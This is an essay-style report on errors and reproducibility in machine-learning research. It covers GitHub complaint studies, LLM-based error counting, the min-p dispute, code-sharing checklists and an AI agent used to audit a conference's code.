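A much larger study, *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026), collected GitHub complaints about reproducing results, starting from 12,686 papers accepted at three recent machine-learning conferences. It found 7,553 complaints, concerning 1,149 (9%) of the papers. At each conference, between 52% and 59% of the complaints were classed as "silent wrong setup", meaning that the released materials do not match what the paper describes. This category is broader than silent errors because it includes missing files that a user would soon notice. Cases where the code ran to the end but gave a different number from the paper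 are in a separate, smaller category.

The 9% figure underestimates how many papers have such problems. Li and colleagues left out repositories with more than 100 complaints, users may report only the first problem they find, and code that few people use attracts few complaints. A language model flagged 18 possible problems in three repositories that had no complaints, and the researchers found good evidence for 14 of them.

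### Counting mistakes with a language model

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to list objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or sums, in 2,500 papers from two leading conferences and a journal. After a second pass to remove doubtful cases, the system flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

The researchers checked 316 of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To estimate how many mistakes the system missed, they planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers, and it caught 60%. Correcting the 4.66 mistakes reported per paper for both figures gives 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60, or about 6.5 per paper, assuming planted mistakes are as hard to find as natural ones.

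Few of these mistakes would change a conclusion, and Bianchi and colleagues call most of them minor. More than half are in the mathematics, nearly a third in the text and about 9% in tables and figures. An error in the code might show up in a table or figure, but a mistyped number would look the same. The system read only the papers, so it could not have found the gzip team's rule for ties or the leaks in the civil-war studies.

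### Why the counts do not give a rate

People look for errors where they have a reason to. Readers examined the gzip paper's code because its claim was surprising. The same fault in a paper with a modest claim might have gone unnoticed. Checking papers at random would remove this bias, but it is slow, and many papers can't be checked because their code is missing or doesn't run.

Counts of faulty tools, such as Grusky's count of citations to faulty ROUGE packages, don't give the share of wrong scores, let alone of wrong conclusions.

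Errors that help a new method are also more likely to be published than errors that hurt it. Suppose 200 teams each make a silent error, which raises the new method's score for 100 teams and lowers it for the other 100. Teams with a disappointing score search hard for the cause, and three quarters find it. Teams with a pleasing score have less reason to search, and one quarter find it. That leaves 75 errors that help the new method and 25 that hurt it. If every helpful error produces a reported win, every harmful one prevents it, and conferences accept 40% of papers that report a win and 8% of the others, then 30 helpful errors and two harmful ones get published.

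These numbers are invented, and the real imbalance could be much smaller. In Ferman and Finamor's study, job applicants were only slightly better at catching a planted mistake when the result surprised them. This suggests that the choice of which papers to publish may matter more than selective checking, although the applicants had only one sitting, while a researcher with a disappointing method can look for bugs for months. In a baseline's code, by contrast, errors that lower the score tend to survive because they make the new method look better, as happened with the faulty copies of GRU4Rec.

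### Where corrections end up

The easiest way to report an error is to post it on the code's GitHub page. Of the complaints that Li and colleagues collected, 4,286 were closed and 3,267 were still open. Only 150 of the closed ones had a clear change to the code that resolved the problem. Many of the others may have needed only an explanation, so researchers didn't necessarily ignore them. But a fix on GitHub reaches only people who download the code again, and it doesn't correct the paper. Several forecasting projects still drop the last test batch, two years after that error became public.

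Authors can also correct the result themselves. METR published a note with corrected figures 17 days after it removed the penalty from its code. This seems to be the best outcome, but it depends on authors agreeing that they made a mistake. Jiang took five months to reply about gzip and defended the scoring rule as deliberate.

When a dataset has a new version, later researchers must choose which version to use, and at least one team still reports results on the original Squirrel and Chameleon graphs in its main table.

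Published criticism is slower and can miss the main problem. Two critiques of Muchlinski and colleagues appeared in print, and the team responded with revised code. Kapoor and Narayanan found data leakage in both the original and the revised version. One of the critics had reused the faulty data and so seemed to confirm the result independently.

Retraction is rare. By July 2026, journals had retracted only a few of the many studies that used the doubtful stroke and diabetes tables. Errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, an August 2023 post on the AI Snake Oil blog, mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had been cited more than 600 times by the time somebody discovered leakage in it.

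### The min-p dispute

Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, follows one disputed result for over a year. The result concerns min-p, a rule for choosing each next word when a language model writes, which discards words much less likely than the most likely one. A paper at ICLR 2025, a leading conference, reported that min-p gave better and more varied text than older rules. The organisers picked the paper for a talk, as they did for about the top 1% of submissions.

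Schaeffer's group found that the min-p paper had left out a third of its data from human raters, and that min-p had received about twice as much tuning as its main rival and ten times as much as the simplest rule. When the group tuned every rule equally on a set of mathematics problems, the rules performed about the same. These faults are more in the analysis and comparison than in the code, but they also reach readers through the published results.

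The min-p team added the missing data and withdrew its figures on how many software projects used the method but, according to Schaeffer, did not change its main conclusions. The conference's chairs advised the critics to post a comment on the site that hosts the paper's reviews. Several conferences rejected the critics' own paper, and reviewers at ICML 2026 referred it for an ethics review because of how it treated the min-p team.

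Later papers still relied on the result. One that won a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025 used min-p to test whether a rule designed for variety could stop language models from giving similar answers. Min-p couldn't, and the paper concluded that the remedy must come from training. Schaeffer objects that nobody had shown that min-p increases variety. A talk at ICLR 2026 presented another rule as better than several existing ones, including min-p.

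Schaeffer is a party to the dispute, and the post is angry. It calls the withdrawn usage figures fabricated, but also explains that they came from a search for the text "min-p", which matches many unrelated projects. That sounds more like carelessness than fabrication. The reviewers' concern about singling out one team is also reasonable, though it would apply to almost any correction.

Reports of errors can also be wrong. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) mention in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* that the organisers of the ICML exercise had to withdraw a claim that one paper's result was incorrect, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

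Schaeffer and others have called for a conference track for refutations, and NeurIPS has partly done this. Its *MLRC 2026* announced that a long-running challenge to reproduce published results would become an official part of the 2026 conference, and that careful failures to reproduce count as much as successes. But the papers appear in a separate journal, *TMLR*, and not in the NeurIPS proceedings, where the original claims often appear.

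### Do rules about code help?

Most large conferences now ask authors to fill in a checklist that includes whether their code is public. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024, and found that the share of experimental papers with both public code and public data rose from 11% to 64%.

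The checklists don't seem to have caused the rise. The table shows how fast two practices spread, in percentage points per year, before and after each conference introduced its rule.

| Conference | Year of rule | Public code, before | Public code, after | Hardware described, before | Hardware described, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2019 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 11.7 |
| AAAI | 2021 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
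| IJCAI | 2021 | 4.8 | 5.2 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| ICLR (optional statement) | 2022 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| ICML | 2023 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 7.4 |

Code sharing was already growing by about five percentage points a year, and that growth did not speed up much anywhere. Descriptions of hardware, which take a sentence to add, became much more common at NeurIPS and ICML. The slowdown in code sharing at ICLR and ICML may only mean that most authors who were willing to share code were already doing so. ICML's "after" period also covers only two years.

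Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers that others could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. They did not rerun anything. They took the success rates from Gundersen and colleagues' attempts on 22 papers, which were 86% with code and data and 33% with data only, and applied them to the papers of each year. For 2024 this gives:

0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

The 86% comes from six successes in seven attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 97%. A successful reproduction can also repeat a silent error. Public code lets others find the error, as it did in the civil-war papers.

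Few studies directly test such rules. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 101 papers for *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* and note that many articles recommend ways to improve reproducibility without evidence that they work.

STAI-X 2026, a small conference, checked the code of all 36 accepted papers before publication and would not publish a paper with an unresolved problem. For each table and figure, authors first listed the command that produces it and how much of it the released code can reproduce. An AI agent then spent up to 30 minutes on each of 133 results, and people decided which of the problems it reported to send to the authors.

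The agent got output for 48 of the 133 results. The organisers raised 20 problems in ten papers, including missing code, crashes and differences between code and paper. Authors repaired or explained all of them, in one case within 15 hours of a final question. Some results remained unconfirmed because the full experiments were too long to run or the data were private. Three results that ran successfully still needed a correction or explanation, so checking only that the code runs would have missed these problems.

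Dong and colleagues then repeated the audit of the ten papers with and without the authors' lists. The agent asked for changes in 58% of its assessments with the lists and 72% without them. The team read this as a sign that the lists prevent unnecessary requests. But nobody checked which assessments were right, so the lists may also have prevented some justified ones. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier test of an AI assistant that assessed NeurIPS checklists, in which authors got better marks by rewording their explanations without changing their papers.
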